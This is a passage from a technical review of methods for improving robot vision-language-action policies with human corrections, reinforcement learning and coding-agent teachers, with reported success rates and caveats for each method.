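FlowDAgger still lowered success on one pushing task from 96 to 56 per cent. But because the VLA itself has not changed, switching off the small network restores the original behaviour. Leaving the VLA unchanged also means that FlowDAgger can only select movements the VLA can already produce, so a movement far outside its training data still requires new training.

### A general rule from a few takeovers

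Copying an action does not tell the robot why the person stepped in. If someone lifts a mug to avoid hitting a coffee machine, the useful lesson is to keep clear of the machine, but the exact path only suits that kitchen. Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIERECOVER*, try to recover the lesson:

1. The operator takes over, solves the problem and describes the correction in words. They also name its type, so that similar corrections can share a rule.
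2. A vision-language model identifies the objects and parts involved, and the computer represents them as points in three-dimensional space.
3. The model writes a short program with a gate and a cost. The gate might switch on when a mug is close to the plate, and the cost might then rise as the mug tilts.
4. The computer checks the program against the recording. The cost must be higher just before the takeover than during the correction, or the model has to revise the program.
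5. In later runs, steering begins when the cost rises above the lowest level recorded while the gate was on before earlier takeovers. The frozen VLA proposes several movements, the computer predicts where each would move the points, and the robot carries out the one with the lowest cost.

Bahety and colleagues used three to six corrections per task on three physical tasks, such as loading a coffee pod. The robot completed an average of 61.0 per cent of the task stages, compared with 35.1 per cent for the next-best method. This measure gives credit for partly finished tasks, so the share of tasks fully completed could be lower. The robot did better with corrections than with the uncorrected VLA in both the original scenes and new ones, but the evidence was inconclusive when only the positions of the objects changed.

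In a simulated mug task, OopsieRecover reached 84 per cent success after eight corrections, while a version of HG-DAgger reached 28 per cent. The paper is inconsistent about whether HG-DAgger had received the same number of corrections or three times as many. OopsieRecover used the simulator itself to predict the result of each proposed movement, an advantage that no physical robot has.

A rule against hitting a steam handle, derived from a single takeover, prevented the collision in all ten new scenes. The researchers steered the robot towards the handle each time, so the test does not show how often the rule would interfere with a run that was going well.

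### One sentence after a failure

Kwon and colleagues asked even less of the person, who watched a recording of a failed run and wrote one sentence, such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model converted the sentence into a direction, a size and a time window. The computer then added a small correction to the VLA's commands during that window, and the VLA did the rest.

In the physical test, the researchers moved the base of a robot arm, which made π0.5 miss its grasps. They ran three sets of ten pick-and-place trials in each condition. A person wrote one sentence for each failing set, which took 40 to 80 seconds, and the robot used that sentence in all ten trials. Successes rose from 10 to 30 out of 30 in each of two conditions with a familiar object, and from 2 to 24 out of 30 with a new one.

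The method can correct only failures in which the robot reaches the right object but moves it too far, too little or with the wrong force. Kwon and colleagues sorted the failures of two VLAs on 74 simulated instructions and found this kind in about 22 per cent of the failing instructions. In the rest, the robot misunderstood the instruction, chose the wrong object or abandoned a later step, which a short push cannot correct. On the physical robot, folding a shirt and stacking boxes stayed at 0 successes out of 30.

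Even a suitable sentence can do harm if the robot applies it in every run. In a simulated microwave task, π0.5 succeeded in 41 of 50 runs. One correction fixed five of the nine failures but caused eight of the 41 successful runs to fail, for a net loss of three. OopsieRecover's gate is meant to avoid such losses by intervening on the VLA only when trouble appears. The sentence also has no lasting effect on the policy, so a new task or another move of the base requires a new sentence.

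### Learning from the decision to step in

A policy that copies an expert perfectly also copies the expert's weaknesses. This matters with robot arms, because people are slower and clumsier by remote control than with their own hands. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) starts from the idea that people can recognise a mistake more easily than they can correct it. It gives the action just before a person takes over a reward of −1 and every other action a reward of 0. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to avoid both takeovers and the earlier actions that lead to them.

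Their theory shows how this can raise the ceiling. Let E be the gap between the expert and the best possible policy. Let J be the same gap for the policy that the supervisor has in mind when judging the robot. The bounds on the learner's gap are

DAgger: E + δε/(1 − γ)

RLIF: min(E, J) + δε/(1 − γ)

Here δ is how much worse an action must be before the supervisor steps in, ε measures how often the learner's actions differ from those of the expert and the imagined policy, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Someone who drives badly but can recognize good driving has a large E and a small J.

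The simulation results are consistent with this. On a two-legged walker, with an expert that scored about 20 per cent of the reference level, RLIF reached 103 per cent and HG-DAgger 12 per cent. With an expert at 110 per cent, RLIF reached 109 per cent and the best version of HG-DAgger 113 per cent. Using rewards therefore helped greatly with the poor expert but made little difference with the good one.

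These results also depend on how well the supervisor judges when to step in. The programmed supervisor could act badly, but it timed its takeovers using a separate estimate of good behaviour. With random takeovers, RLIF's score with the poor expert fell to 19 per cent. The eight people in the *Q-OIL* study did not base their takeovers closely on the quality of the robot's current action, so human timing may be less useful than the program's.

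RLIF did work with a person on a physical robot. The robot learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres and succeeded in every test after six rounds, or 20 minutes including resets and computing. It also learned to unfold a cloth, and succeeded 95 per cent of the time after seven rounds.

### Adding a reward for success

RLIF receives no reward when the robot completes the task. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) adds one in its system, HIL-SERL. An image classifier trained on about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure gives the reward when the task is complete. The robot starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations and then practises, and a person takes over when it is stuck or heading for trouble. Half of each training batch comes from the demonstrations and corrections, and half from the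 robot's practice, which also includes the corrections.

HIL-SERL begins with a pretrained image network but learns the movements from scratch. On tasks such as fitting computer parts and assembling a shelf, it averaged 100 per cent success, compared with 49.7 per cent for imitation from the same number of human-recorded runs. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, but fitting a timing belt took 6. A human supervised this training, so the operator's total time was much longer than the time spent on corrections.

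The robot also took 5.4 seconds per task on average, compared with 9.6 for the imitation policy. The discount factor encourages speed. If γ is 0.99, success after 50 steps is worth 0.61 and success after 100 steps only 0.37. Imitation learning has no such incentive, so its policy tends to copy the operator's pace.

Luo and colleagues advise operators to make specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. If a person repeatedly takes over for long periods and finishes the task, the learner overestimates the value of the earlier states. The expert always finishes the run in TimelyDAgger, but this problem does not arise because the method copies the expert's actions without estimating the value of states.

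### Corrections as limits on exploration

Learning from scratch becomes much harder when tasks are longer. HIL-SERL's single tasks took less than 14 seconds each. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, tested it on two tasks lasting up to about a minute. It started with about 20 runs of human corrections, then had 70 practice runs on one task and 25 on the other. It never succeeded, and the operator had to control the robot for more than 90 per cent of the time.

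BEE instead starts from π0.5, fine-tuned on 200 to 900 demonstrations of each task and then frozen. A small network adjusts the movements that the VLA proposes, and reinforcement learning trains this network to complete the task. Another network uses the corrections to predict how a person would change each proposal and how consistent people are about it. The adjusted movement should satisfy

(1/D) Σ (aᵢ − hᵢ)²/σᵢ² ≤ ε

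where D is the number of values that describe the movement, aᵢ is one of these values, hᵢ is the predicted human choice for it, σᵢ is the predicted spread of human choices and ε is the limit. When the robot plugged in a phone charger, corrections varied about three times as much for the least consistent joint as for the most consistent one. The same departure from the human choice therefore counts about nine times as much for the most consistent joint, and the robot has more freedom to experiment with the others.

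Zhao and colleagues compared BEE with two other ways to improve a frozen VLA. DSRL chooses the VLA's noise by reinforcement learning without human corrections. RLT, like BEE, learns from rewards and corrections, but does not model how consistent the corrections are. Each success rate comes from 60 trials:

| Task | VLA alone | DSRL | RLT | BEE | Human control while training BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
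| Plugging in a charger | 90.0% | 93.3% | 58.3% | 100.0% | 12.2% |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0.0% | 13.3% | 21.7% | 85.0% | 17.0% |
| Aligning a cloth | 36.7% | 31.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% | 65.3% |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28.3% | 30.0% | 76.7% | 90.0% | 27.4% |
| Average | 38.8% | 42.1% | 57.5% | 91.2% | 30.5% |

The 91.2 per cent average includes a simulated task, and the rates for the charger and the cloth cover only the final, most precise part of each task. BEE also needed much more human help than FlowDAgger or OopsieRecover. For each physical task, it used about 20 runs of corrections collected in advance and 70 further runs. In the cloth task, a person controlled the robot for almost two thirds of those 70 runs.

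On the charger task, Zhao and colleagues also tried ordinary DAgger, which lowered success from 90 to 63.3 per cent. By the formula for the gain, the policy must have failed in at least about 30 per cent of the cases where it had previously succeeded. Imitating corrections does not always lower success, since FlowDAgger improved strong policies this way, but it is risky when the corrections are inconsistent and the policy already works.

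### Telling the policy which actions were better

Physical Intelligence, the company that developed π0.5, takes a different approach and retrains the whole VLA. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe a method called RECAP that learns from demonstrations, corrections and the robot's own successes and failures:

1. The robot attempts the task, sometimes with human corrections, and a person records whether it succeeded.
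2. A value network learns to estimate how many steps remain until success.
3. The computer uses these estimates to work out whether each recorded action led to faster or slower progress than expected.
4. The VLA trains on all the actions, with an extra input that marks each one as better or worse. When the robot works, this input asks for the better kind.

Suppose the value network predicts 40 more steps. If it predicts 25 after the robot has taken 10, the total has fallen from 40 to 35, so those actions saved 5 steps. If it instead predicts 45, the total has risen to 55, so they added 15. The label keeps the VLA from imitating bad actions, so they remain useful as training data.

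On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. These results do not separate the effect of the corrections from that of practice and rewards. The VLA had also learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, so the results do not show that a few corrections are enough by themselves.

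### Imitation and reward on the same tasks

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PathTime-VLA*, tested corrections and rewards one after the other on a single physical robot. Their VLA predicts the path of a movement separately from its timing, because recordings from remote control include delays that the robot has no reason to copy. The training had four stages:

- BC on 30 demonstrations per task gave the first policy.
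- Human corrections increased the data to 60 recordings per task, and the policy retrained on all of them.
- Reinforcement learning then chose the speed of each short stretch of movement, with a reward for success and a small penalty for going slowly.
- Finally, the part of the network that plans paths trained on the recorded human paths and on the robot's own paths, with more weight on those that had worked well.

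The table shows the number of successes in 60 trials and the average time of the successful ones:

| Training | Successes | Inserting a peg | Opening a microwave | Putting tape in a drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 43 | 14.3 s | 30.3 s | 26.2 s |
| BC and corrections | 57 | 17.7 s | 32.1 s | 23.4 s |
| With learned speed | 55 | 9.4 s | 16.7 s | 16.4 s |
| With learned speed and refined paths | 58 | 9.1 s | 15.4 s | 14.2 s |

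Corrections made the robot more reliable, and rewards then made it faster. The largest improvement from corrections was in peg insertion, where successes rose from 9 to 19 out of 20. In the drawer task, the policy already succeeded in 19 of 20 trials, and corrections did not change that. Huang and colleagues did not test adding 30 demonstrations instead of corrections, so some of the improvement could have come from having twice as much data.

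The differences between 55, 57 and 58 successes are too small to interpret. A policy that succeeds in 57 of 60 trials could have a true success rate anywhere from about 86 to 98 per cent. Reinforcement learning could improve speed much more than reliability, because the operator worked slowly and the imitation-learned policy failed only three times.

Some of that speed did not require reinforcement learning. At double speed, the corrected policy opened the microwave about 151 times an hour, allowing for failures, compared with 132 for the learned speed before the paths were refined. But no single speed suited every task. At triple speed, successes in the drawer task fell from 19 to 5 out of 20. *ReF-HIL* (2026), which compares human-guided methods on five physical tasks, also measures success, human intervention and speed separately.

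### Software agents as teachers

*Agentic-Teacher* (Teng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human teacher with coding agents, language models that can write and run programs. An agent looks through the VLA's failed runs, finds where each one started to go wrong and groups similar failures. It then restores the simulator to a point at or before the mistake and writes a program to finish the task from there. If the program fails, the agent studies the result and tries again.

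A successful program is not automatically a good teacher, because its movements may be repetitive or very unlike the VLA's. The system therefore adds some random noise to the movements, removes idle moments and discards recordings on which the original VLA has an unusually high training loss. The VLA then trains on what remains, along with its own successful runs. In simulation, with 50 trials per task, the success rates were:

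| Tasks | Before | Training on the VLA's own successes | Agentic-Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 79.4% | 81.4% | 87.8% |
| MetaWorld-10 | 80.4% | 85.2% | 90.6% |
| Three RoboCasa tasks | 0% | not possible | 30.0% |

On the RoboCasa tasks, the VLA had no successes to learn from, so all the useful examples came from the agent. After training, it still sometimes failed near the end of long tasks.

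Kwon and colleagues had much less success with a software teacher. They asked GPT-5 mini, a small language model, to watch a failed run and write the same kind of short correction a person would. It repaired none of the failures in up to ten attempts. Teng and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and let it call perception and control tools and test whole programs. The two studies therefore do not show which difference mattered most.

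Agentic-Teacher doesn't need a person to correct each failure, but someone has to set up its tools and a way to check for success. It also relies on restoring the simulator to an exact moment before a mistake, so a similar system for a physical robot would need a reliable simulation of the robot's surroundings or a person to reset the scene.

### Few trials in familiar scenes

Repeated tests in the same scenes can make the evidence look broader than it is. Huang and colleagues ran 600 physical trials, but they tested every policy from the same 20 starting conditions for each task. This makes the comparison between policies fairer, but the trials cover only 60 situations. In Kwon and colleagues' physical test, the person wrote each sentence for the same set of conditions in which the robot then used it, so the test does not show whether the sentence would work elsewhere.

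In OopsieRecover's simulations, training on human corrections, as HG-DAgger does, improved success when the robot started from states where people had given corrections, but the improvement did not extend to new object positions or new scenes.

Training can also turn out differently when repeated. The BEE study reports how much success varied between three rounds of tests, but this does not measure the variation from collecting new corrections and retraining the policy.

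Forgetting is harder to detect because it may appear only in tasks that nobody tests. The physical trials of FlowDAgger, OopsieRecover and BEE measured success on the tasks that received corrections. Murray and colleagues checked five other tasks, but only in simulation, where ordinary fine-tuning doubled success on the hammer task and destroyed performance on nearly all the others they tested.
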